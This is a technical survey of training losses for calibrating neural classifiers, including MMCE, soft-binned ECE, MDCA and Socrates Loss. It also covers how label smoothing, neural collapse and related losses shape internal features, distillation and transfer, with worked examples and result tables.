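
### Why ECE makes a poor training loss

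ECE depends on each prediction's confidence, its bin and whether it is correct, but only the confidence gives a usable gradient. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which predictions are correct, so accuracy stays constant and then jumps. Bin assignments also change in jumps. If a prediction's confidence rises from 0.899 to 0.901, it may move to another bin and change ECE abruptly, but the gradient contains no information about the bin boundary.

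Within a bin, the gradient on confidence is the same for every prediction. In the earlier example of ten predictions, six have confidence 0.95 (five right) and four have confidence 0.75 (two right). Both bins are overconfident, so the gradient is 1/10 for all ten, and a training step pushes down confidence in the seven correct predictions as hard as in the three wrong ones.

Small batches make the problem worse because calibration error estimated from few predictions is noisy. If a perfectly calibrated network makes eight predictions at 0.8, the gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin averages about 12 percentage points by chance alone. With 800 predictions, it would average about 1 point. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) tried batch-averaged ECE as the loss for fitting a linear correction to a network's logits. Training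 became unstable, so the paper added regularisation to stabilise it.

### MMCE: comparing predictions in pairs

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, did away with bins. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, over $m$ predictions is

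$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,e^{-|r_i-r_j|/0.4}.$$

The exponential factor, called the kernel, is 1 for two predictions with equal confidence and 0.61 for two that are 0.2 apart. If a network is overconfident around some confidence level, the differences $c_i - r_i$ there sum to a negative number, and their products sum to a positive one. Kumar and colleagues proved that, over the whole population, MMCE is zero only for a perfectly calibrated network.

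In the ten-prediction example, the differences sum to −0.70 at 0.95 and −1.00 at 0.75. The squared MMCE is (0.49 + 1.00 + 2 × 0.70 × 1.00 × 0.61)/100 = 0.0234, so MMCE is 0.153, slightly below the ECE of 0.17. If all four predictions at 0.75 had been right, that group would have been underconfident by the same amount, so ECE would still be 0.17. MMCE would drop to 0.080, because a wide kernel lets opposite errors partly cancel, as a wide bin does.

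During training, the gradient passes through the confidences and treats $c_i$ as fixed. Errors are rarer on training data than on new data, so Kumar and colleagues reweighted each batch to make correct and incorrect predictions count equally. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 4.3% with cross-entropy, 3.2% with plain MMCE and 1.2% with the reweighted version.

However, the reweighted measure is no longer lowest at perfect calibration. For a classifier that always reports confidence $r$, the square of the measure is $(2r-1)^2$ regardless of accuracy, so minimizing it would lower the confidence of a classifier that is right 70% of the time from 0.7 towards 0.5. Part of the measure's success therefore probably comes from a bias towards low confidence that offsets overfitting, as with label smoothing and focal loss.

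The table shows ECE in percent for some of their networks, with the reweighted penalty:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | MMCE | Cross-entropy, temperature-scaled | MMCE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.0 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 16.5 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
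| IMDB film reviews, attention network | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| SST film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

MMCE improved on plain cross-entropy in every case, but temperature scaling of the cross-entropy network beat MMCE alone in seven of the ten cases that compared them. MMCE's large win on 20 Newsgroups is doubtful because temperature scaling barely helped there, whereas it removed most of the calibration error of a similar network in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests.

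Kumar and colleagues also argued for MMCE on the grounds that it leaves more predictions at high confidence. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 trained with MMCE put 72% of test images above 0.99 and got 99.7% of those right. Temperature scaling left only 40% above 0.99, with nearly the same accuracy. This is an advantage for applications that act automatically on near-certain predictions. The pairwise sum added no more than 10% to training time.

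### Soft bins and a soft count of uncertain errors

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but blurred their edges. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin. For confidence $c$, the share of bin $j$, whose centre is $\xi_j$, is

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_l e^{-(c-\xi_l)^2/T}},$$

where $T$ sets the amount of blur. With ten bins and $T = 0.01$, a prediction at 0.93 belongs 63% to the bin centred on 0.95, 35% to the one centred on 0.85 and nearly all the rest to the next one down. With $T = 0.0001$ it belongs almost entirely to the top bin. Soft-binned ECE uses these shares as weights when it computes each bin's size, accuracy and mean confidence. A small change in confidence now changes the shares smoothly, so the gradient reflects them.

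Soft-binned ECE still treats each prediction as either right or wrong. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) smooths correctness too, and criticises soft-binned ECE for inaccurate estimates in the outermost bins, where an overconfident network puts most of its predictions. Lane reports that the *Meta-Calibration* version tracks ordinary ECE more closely and gives better-calibrated networks.

Karandikar and colleagues also revised an older penalty, accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC). It sorts predictions by whether they are accurate and by whether the entropy of the output is below a threshold $\kappa$, which makes them "certain". The penalty is

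$$\log\Bigl(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\Bigr),$$

where, for example, $n_{AU}$ counts the accurate but uncertain predictions. The original version weighted inaccurate predictions by one minus their confidence, so a network could shrink the "inaccurate and certain" count by becoming *more* confident in its errors. Soft AvUC drops those confidence weights and replaces the threshold with a smooth curve.

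Soft AvUC uses entropy, so it depends on the wrong-class probabilities. The outputs A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) have 68% and 50% of the maximum entropy. With a threshold of 60% and a fairly sharp curve ($T = 0.1$), A is treated as 97% uncertain and B as 2%. If the prediction is right, the penalty is lower for B, whereas the flattening losses favour A. If the prediction is wrong, the penalty is lower for A. Soft AvUC reaches its minimum only when every correct prediction has zero entropy and every error has maximum entropy, so it rewards separating right from wrong predictions more than it rewards calibration.

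On CIFAR-100, Karandikar and colleagues reduced calibration error by 82% relative to cross-entropy, and by 70% relative to cross-entropy after rescaling, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. They used a squared version of ECE, so their absolute values are not comparable with those above. Soft AvUC had the largest effect across datasets, followed by MMCE and soft-binned ECE. They also used soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy to choose the temperature after training, which gave lower calibration error than standard temperature scaling, especially on corrupted images.

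*ESD* (2023) notes that each of these penalties has settings to tune besides its weight. MMCE needs a kernel width, soft-binned ECE needs a number of bins and an amount of blur, and soft AvUC needs an entropy threshold and an amount of blur.

### MDCA: every class, one batch

MMCE and soft-binned ECE use only the top probability. The multi-class difference of confidence and accuracy, or MDCA, from *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, covers all the classes. For each class, it compares the mean probability over the batch with the share of examples that carry that label:

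$$\text{MDCA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,k} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,k}\right|$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $i$, $y_{i,k}$ is the one-hot label, $N$ is the batch size and $K$ the number of classes. There are no bins, and the labels do not depend on the network, so no accuracy term jumps during training. Consider a batch of four photographs and three classes:

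| Photograph | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Mean probability** | 0.625 | 0.145 | 0.230 |
| **Share of labels** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **Gap** | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.020 |

MDCA is the average of the gaps, 0.083. The network overestimates dogs and underestimates the other two classes, so MDCA's gradient lowers the dog logit in all four photographs. For the misclassified cat, this reinforces cross-entropy, and most of the probability taken from dog goes to cat. For the first dog photograph, it opposes cross-entropy and, at $\lambda = 1$, cancels 60% of the cross-entropy gradient. The penalty restrains confidence through this opposition, and it acts directly on non-target probabilities.

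But MDCA compares only totals, so it can be zero even when every answer is wrong. This would happen if the network labelled the four photographs cat, truck, dog and dog, each with 100% confidence. The main loss therefore has to match the right probabilities to the right images. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* reports that combining MDCA with focal loss gave the lowest calibration error of all the training and post-training methods compared.

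Kugathasan and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Alignment of Confidence and Certainty for Network Calibration*, kept the same form but replaced the label shares with a measure of certainty. They ran the last layer several times with random features switched off and treated a small variance in a class's logit as high certainty. This measure does not depend on the labels. Because class probabilities sum to one, the penalty can reach zero only if the average certainties also sum to one, however clear the images are.

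### Low penalties that do not help

A network that always outputs the class frequencies has zero ECE, MMCE and MDCA over a whole dataset, even though it is as uninformative as the constant classifier described earlier. These methods therefore add the penalty to cross-entropy or another classification loss. In principle, adding it to cross-entropy has an advantage over label smoothing and focal loss, because the true probabilities minimise cross-entropy and have no calibration error. They therefore minimise the sum too, provided the penalty measures calibration accurately. Batch noise makes the penalty less accurate, and reweighted MMCE and soft AvUC do not measure calibration exactly.

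*h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to penalties based on bins. Cross-entropy gives each prediction its own target, whereas a binned penalty only matches averages within each bin. Many different outputs therefore have zero error for one choice of bins, and some of them have a large error for another.

Memorisation is harder to deal with. When training accuracy reaches 100%, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so lowering ECE or MMCE means raising confidence towards 1. The penalty then pushes in the same direction as cross-entropy, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their reweighting helps only when a batch contains some errors. MDCA gives little help either. In a class-balanced batch where every target gets 0.9 and the wrong classes share the rest equally, all the gaps are zero, so the penalty does not change confidence.

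One way around this problem is to measure calibration on examples the network has not memorised. *Meta-Calibration* uses its smooth ECE on held-out data to learn how much label smoothing to apply. For memorised datasets, Karandikar and colleagues propose interleaved training, and report that the penalties still reduce test ECE with it. Another option is to combine MDCA with focal loss, which slows the growth of confidence on examples the network already classifies correctly.

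### When a proper loss is enough

Cross-entropy alone can produce a calibrated network if it is minimised well enough on the population. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) made this precise for yes-or-no outcomes, requiring only that no simple adjustment of the network's output would lower the expected loss much. This condition is much weaker than finding the true probabilities.

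For squared error, the argument is short. Let $f$ be the predicted probability and $y$ the outcome, 0 or 1. An allowed adjustment replaces $f$ with $f + \eta(f)$, where $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than $f$ itself. Define the smooth calibration error $s$ as the largest value of $E[(y-f)\,\eta(f)]$ over all such functions. It is zero for a calibrated network, because $y - f$ then averages zero at every value of $f$. If $s$ is positive, take the $\eta$ that attains it and add $s\,\eta(f)$ to the output. The expected squared error changes by

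$$-2s\,E[(y-f)\,\eta(f)] + s^2 E[\eta(f)^2] \;\le\; -2s^2 + s^2 = -s^2.$$

Some allowed adjustment therefore always reduces a miscalibrated network's loss by at least $s^2$, and none reduces it by more than $2s$. In the ten-prediction example, $s$ is 0.17, so the largest possible reduction is between 0.029 and 0.34. Replacing each confidence with its bin's accuracy, as before, reduces the loss by 0.033. The paper proves a similar result for cross-entropy, with the adjustments applied to the logits.

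A deep network can often represent such an adjustment with a small change to its last layers, so a well-trained network should gain little from one. But the theorem concerns the expected loss on new data. A network that has memorised its training set has almost no training loss left to reduce, yet temperature scaling may still lower its loss on held-out data considerably. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when training and test loss are close, but not for the overfitted networks that Guo and colleagues studied. It also suggests that a calibration penalty adds little unless it counteracts overfitting or uses data that the network has not already fitted through the main loss.

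### Medical image segmentation

Small batches are less of a problem in segmentation, because a single scan supplies many predictions, one for each voxel (the 3D equivalent of a pixel). *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes a calibration penalty for each image. The penalty uses average calibration error (ACE), which gives every bin equal weight. ECE weights bins by how many predictions they contain, so the easy background voxels dominate it and it barely reflects calibration at uncertain tissue boundaries.

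They tested 20 hard bins and 20 soft ones on scans of the heart (ACDC), abdominal organs (AMOS), brain tumours (BraTS) and kidney tumours (KiTS). The baseline loss combined cross-entropy with the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one (1 is perfect). Each cell gives the Dice score, then the ACE averaged over images:

| Scans | Baseline | Temperature scaling | Hard-bin penalty | Soft-bin penalty |
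|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.871 / 0.136 | 0.871 / 0.102 | 0.870 / 0.101 | 0.864 / 0.073 |
| Abdomen | 0.883 / 0.107 | 0.883 / 0.093 | 0.881 / 0.103 | 0.879 / 0.087 |
| Brain tumours | 0.905 / 0.146 | 0.905 / 0.135 | 0.905 / 0.132 | 0.888 / 0.102 |
| Kidney tumours | 0.859 / 0.171 | 0.859 / 0.145 | 0.863 / 0.131 | 0.860 / 0.109 |

The hard-bin penalty reduced ACE without much effect on Dice, so hard bins can work as a training loss when they contain enough predictions. It did about as well as temperature scaling, which requires far less computation. The soft-bin penalty gave the best calibration on all four datasets but significantly lowered Dice on three. Barfoot and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between bins, which smooths the probabilities and blurs the boundaries of the segmented region. On the heart scans, increasing the penalty weight improved calibration further, but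 with soft bins it also lowered Dice further.

When all the voxels in a dataset are pooled before computing ACE, the soft penalty's advantage over temperature scaling grows on the heart scans (0.035 against 0.073) but shrinks on the other three datasets, including the abdominal scans (0.029 against 0.033) and the kidney scans (0.085 against 0.088). Barfoot and colleagues fitted the temperature in a single pass over the validation data with a small learning rate, so it may not have reached its best value. The penalties improved the measure they optimised more reliably than other measures, and neither version significantly reduced ECE on the abdominal or kidney scans.

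### Socrates Loss: an extra "unknown" class

Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, took a different approach that does not compute calibration error at all. They add an output for an "unknown" class, with probability $p_u$, and use the loss

$$L = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\bigl[\tau\log p_t + \beta(1-\tau)\log p_u\bigr].$$

The factor in front comes from focal loss. The number $\tau$ is a soft target for the labelled class. It starts at 1 and moves a little towards the network's probability for that class at each epoch. For example, if the old target is 1, the network's probability is 0.5, and the update keeps 90% of the old target, the new target is 0.95. Examples that stay hard therefore get softer targets, which reduces the pressure to memorise them.

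The weight $\beta$ is the largest wrong-class probability minus $p_u$, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the target has probability 0.50, the most likely wrong class 0.35 and "unknown" 0.08. Then $\beta$ is 0.27, and the loss rewards the network for raising $p_u$. If "unknown" had 0.35 and that wrong class 0.08, $\beta$ would be zero and the reward would disappear. The weight is intended to make the network assign probability not given to the target to "unknown" rather than to a specific wrong class.

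Socrates Loss had the lowest ECE of seven training losses in four of seven combinations of dataset and network. The comparison with temperature-scaled cross-entropy was closer:

| Dataset and network | Socrates Loss, ECE (%) | Cross-entropy, temperature-scaled, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.39 | 4.67 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 2.49 | 1.57 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 0.81 | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
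| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.86 | 2.90 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 4.10 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained vision transformer | 5.30 | 7.60 |

Accuracy was similar within each row except the last, where Socrates Loss reached 91.8% and cross-entropy averaged 74.5% with very large differences between runs.

Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of networks trained with Socrates Loss in all seven cases. On Food-101, for example, ECE rose from 0.81% to 7.34%. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being meant to correct overconfidence, when their networks were mostly not overconfident. But a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, and a temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a well-fitted temperature should rarely make calibration this much worse. The fitting procedure may have been at fault, in which case the results for cross-entropy with temperature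 scaling could also understate how well that method works.

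## What the losses do to internal features

Every loss described so far is computed from the output probabilities, but minimising it changes the whole network. The last layer computes the logits from the penultimate features (the activations of the last hidden layer), so a loss that favours particular probabilities also favours particular positions for the features. These positions matter when engineers reuse the features, for example to train a smaller network, classify new kinds of images or detect unfamiliar inputs.

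### Equal probabilities mean equal distances

Let $x$ be the penultimate features of an example and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. Ignoring biases, the logit is $z_k = x \cdot w_k$. Müller and colleagues think of $w_k$ as a template for the class, because

$$\lVert x - w_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2z_k + \lVert w_k\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes. A higher logit therefore means a shorter distance to the template. Subtracting the target's equation from that of a wrong class gives

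$$\lVert x - w_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x - w_t\rVert^2 = 2(z_t - z_k).$$

For output A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), the right-hand side is 3.89 for every wrong class, so the features are equally far from all three wrong templates. For B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), the right-hand side is 1.83 for the second class and 8.50 for the other two. If the classes are dog, cat, truck and ship, B's features are much closer to the cat template than to the truck or ship template.

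Label smoothing sets a target for the gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when each gap is 4.51, which gives nine linear equations for an example's features. The differences between templates normally span a nine-dimensional space, and the equations have exactly one solution in it. At the optimum, the features of all examples in a class therefore project to the same point in that space. Feature components orthogonal to the space do not affect the probabilities, so smoothing does not restrict them.

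Plain cross-entropy has no such point. Reverse cross-entropy and the other losses that flatten only the wrong classes do not limit the target logit, so they allow a line of positions.

Exact equidistance also requires enough features. Image classifiers usually have more features than classes, but the translation model that Müller and colleagues studied had about 30,000 tokens and only 512 features, so it could not keep every template equally far from the others.

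### The clusters that label smoothing produces

To see this effect in trained networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes, found the plane through their templates and projected the features of examples onto it. With one-hot labels, each class formed a broad cluster. With label smoothing of 0.1, the training examples formed much tighter clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. The pattern appeared in AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. The tighter clustering did not depend on better accuracy, since AlexNet scored 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it.

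ImageNet has many similar classes, so the researchers also projected toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). With one-hot labels, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and individual poodles varied continuously in their distance from the tench. With label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench template, which removed almost all of that variation.

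Validation images clustered less tightly. On CIFAR-100, one class that was very compact in training spread towards the centre of the triangle in validation, and its confidences covered the full range. A network can therefore give nearly identical outputs for its training examples and still be reasonably calibrated on new ones.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the logits reveal about which training image produced them. They took 300 aeroplanes and 300 dogs, altered each image at random, and recorded the difference between the aeroplane and dog logits. The mutual information between image and difference would be $\log 600 = 6.40$ if the difference identified every image, and $\log 2 = 0.69$ if it identified only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, and in the later stages was only slightly above $\log 2$. The estimate is rough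 because it uses five altered copies per image and assumes Gaussian variation. It also uses only one pair of logits, so it would miss information in the others, such as some aeroplanes' resemblance to ships.

### The dispute over distillation

In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes are useful because they show which other classes an image resembles, information that the label doesn't contain. Engineers often use a temperature above 1 during this training to make these small probabilities count for more.

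On MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained a teacher with one-hot labels and dropout. Its test error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. Because dropout also changed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment was cleaner. Students distilled at various temperatures from teachers trained on one-hot labels all outperformed students trained with label smoothing and no teacher. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than the students with no teacher, and sometimes did worse, even though smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

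Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. With a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet and no temperature adjustment, training the teacher with label smoothing raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. The smoothed and unsmoothed teachers were almost equally accurate, so teacher quality hardly explains the gain. Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing erases information but argue that the erased information mainly concerns dissimilar classes, which are easy to tell apart without it. In their projections, smoothing moved the clusters of toy and miniature poodles further apart, which should help a student distinguish similar classes.

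They also measured the erasure using the average variance of a network's output probabilities within each class, which smoothing reduced by at most 4%. However, large probabilities dominate this variance, so it would barely change if smoothing erased the small differences between wrong classes that distillation at a high temperature uses.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two results by varying the temperature. Each cell gives student accuracy in percent with an unsmoothed teacher, then with a smoothed one. The teacher was always a ResNet-50:

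| Dataset and student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 |
| Bird species, MobileNet-V2 | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 |

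At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in every row. Higher temperatures did the most harm when a smoothed teacher was paired with a small student. With each teacher at its best temperature, the smoothed one was ahead by 0.1 to 0.8 points in four rows and behind by 0.2 points in the fifth.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain this through the student's features. Smoothing leaves some information about which classes resemble each other. On average across 1,300 training images of standard poodles, their smoothed teacher still gave the other two poodle classes more probability than unrelated classes. Raising the temperature brings those probabilities closer to the target class's, so the student's clusters for similar classes move back together, which undoes the benefit that Shen and colleagues described. The clusters generally moved this way for ten classes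 that the researchers examined, but sometimes did so with unsmoothed teachers too.

Softmax arithmetic may also contribute. With a thousand classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a teacher exactly at the smoothed optimum gives the target a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.087 at a temperature of 2 and to 0.020 at a temperature of 3, with the remainder spread evenly over the other 999 classes. A student of such a teacher is then trained mostly to fit a nearly uniform distribution.

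Temperature could explain the MNIST result, because Müller and colleagues trained that student to match the teacher's logits, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It cannot by itself explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the smoothed teachers had a temperature of 1. Those teachers classified nearly all their training images correctly, so their clusters may have retained less information than the ImageNet teachers' clusters.

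### Neural collapse

Tight, evenly spaced clusters also appear without label smoothing if training lasts long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The features of each class converge to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and separated by the largest equal angle possible. The last layer's templates line up with the class means. With three classes the means form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes each pair is 96° apart.

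The usual measure of the first property compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{trace}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero when every class has collapsed to a point.

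*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tracked neural collapse over 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs. With smoothing of 0.05, the clusters tightened faster and ended up tighter than with cross-entropy. The class means were also more evenly spread with smoothing, even when the two losses had produced equally tight clusters. One would expect this from a loss that pushes the wrong-class logits towards equality. The results changed little for smoothing strengths between 0.02 and 0.8, but collapse was weaker outside that range.

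Their theory uses a simplified model that treats the features of each training example as free variables, with weight decay on both the features and the last layer. In this model, cross-entropy and label smoothing both have a fully collapsed optimum and differ only in scale. The logit gap at the optimum follows the earlier formula for label smoothing, with $\alpha$ replaced by

$$s = \alpha + \lambda\sqrt{KN},$$

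where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the geometric mean of the two weight-decay strengths. Weight decay therefore has the same effect on the gap as extra smoothing.

Guo, Ross and colleagues also proved that the loss surface near this optimum is better conditioned with smoothing, meaning its largest and smallest curvatures are closer in size. Gradient descent generally converges faster on such a surface. The proof varies only the features or only the last layer, holding the other fixed, so it only partly explains the speed seen in real networks. It does not explain why the clusters were still tighter after 800 epochs, since the model predicts full collapse for both losses.

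Tighter clusters may also limit how much temperature scaling can improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, smoothing reduced ECE from 5.13% to 3.78%, but after temperature scaling the cross-entropy network had the lower ECE, at 1.41% compared with 1.89%. Cross-entropy also had the lower ECE after scaling on the other two datasets. Guo, Ross and colleagues suggest that collapse pulls misclassified images close to the mean of the wrong class, making the errors more confident. In a CIFAR-10 run, misclassified test images kept moving closer to the wrong mean, and ECE began to rise after epoch 350. But growing logits also raise ECE late in training, so this run does not separate the two causes.

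### Higher accuracy, less transferable features

A network trained on ImageNet often serves as a starting point for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested how the training loss affects this use. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses, tuning the settings of each loss separately. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the penultimate features for each of eight other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the losses and four of the datasets:

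| Training loss | ImageNet | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Separate yes/no loss for each class | 77.9 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout on the penultimate features | 77.5 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 77.7 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
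| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the feature vector and the class's template vector, ignoring their lengths. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy at identifying car models by 23.6 points. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered accuracy on cars by 5.5 points.

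The pets dataset is an exception, probably because it consists of cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet already includes many dog breeds as classes. Features that discard everything except the ImageNet class would still be useful there. Label smoothing also did slightly better than cross-entropy on birds and scenes when a nearest-neighbour classifier replaced the linear one, so the damage depends partly on how the features are used.

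Kornblith and colleagues found that every loss that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more and reduced variation within them. They see a trade-off between discarding differences that do not matter for the original task and keeping differences that a new task may need. The trade-off is not exact, because squared error had by far the worst transfer even though its gain on ImageNet was not statistically significant.

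The hidden layers were similar under all the losses until about the last third of the network, where consistent differences began. The original loss therefore matters much less if engineers retrain all the layers on a new task. Average accuracy after full retraining was 86.2% for cross-entropy, 86.3% for label smoothing and 85.1% for cosine softmax. Most of the shortfall for cosine softmax came from scene photographs, where it scored 56.9% and cross-entropy scored 63.4%.

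### MaxSup: penalising the top logit

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trace part of the clustering to what label smoothing does when a training example is misclassified. They write the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus $\alpha(z_t - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit, and split the extra term in two:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k < z_t}(z_t - z_k) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k > z_t}(z_t - z_k)$$

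The first sum penalises the target logit for exceeding other logits, which restrains confidence. The second is zero when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, and it falls further as the wrong classes' logits rise above the target logit. Zhou and colleagues call this second sum "error amplification".

Their alternative, MaxSup, replaces the target logit in the penalty with the largest logit:

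$$L = -\log p_t + \alpha\bigl(\max_k z_k - \bar z\bigr)$$

For correct predictions this is the same as label smoothing. For errors, it lowers the logit of the wrongly predicted class.

The term "error amplification" is somewhat misleading, because label smoothing weakens the correction of a wrong prediction but does not reverse it. For the output (0.30, 0.60, 0.08, 0.02), with the first class as target and $\alpha = 0.1$, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits reduces the gap between the wrongly predicted class and the target by 1.30 under cross-entropy, 1.20 under label smoothing and 1.40 under MaxSup.

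The accuracy results also suggest a small effect. A vision transformer on ImageNet reached 74.21% with cross-entropy, 75.91% with label smoothing, 75.98% with only the first sum and 76.12% with MaxSup. Adding only the second sum to cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 73.63%, but that test gave the sum a much larger weight than label smoothing does, because it divided by the number of logits above the target's instead of by the number of classes. If one logit out of a thousand is above the target's, the weight is a thousand times larger.

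The effect on features was bigger. On training images, a measure of variation within classes was 0.311 for cross-entropy, 0.263 for label smoothing and 0.293 for MaxSup. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features for CIFAR-10 reached 81.4% accuracy with cross-entropy, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup, so MaxSup avoided nearly all of the drop in transfer accuracy caused by label smoothing. Kornblith and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy much less, from 92.4% to 91.6%, which suggests that the benefit of MaxSup depends on the training set-up.

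Variation within classes also does not always predict how well features transfer. On validation images, a penalty on squared logits preserved more of this variation than MaxSup (0.314 compared with 0.300), yet Kornblith and colleagues found that features trained with this penalty transferred worse than those trained with label smoothing on the food, CIFAR-100 and cars datasets.

MaxSup can differ from label smoothing only while the network misclassifies some training examples. Many ImageNet training examples remain misclassified, but once a network has memorised a small dataset, both methods apply the same penalty and have the same collapsed optimum.

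### Pulling features towards class centres

Centre loss directly penalises the distance between each training example's features and the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested whether the resulting compact clusters help with OOD detection. Ray took features from an early and a late stage of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and scaled them to unit length. The detector measured how far an input lay from the class means relative to the usual spread of features (the Mahalanobis distance). A small additional network combined this distance with the entropy of the output and the similarity between features and class into a single score.

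Ray tested the detector on house numbers from SVHN, CIFAR-100 images from 50 unrelated classes, and Gaussian noise. The average AUROC was 94.8% without centre loss and 93.7% with it, although centre loss improved classification accuracy. Ray attributes the lower AUROC to overly tight clusters narrowing the margins between classes and distorting the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

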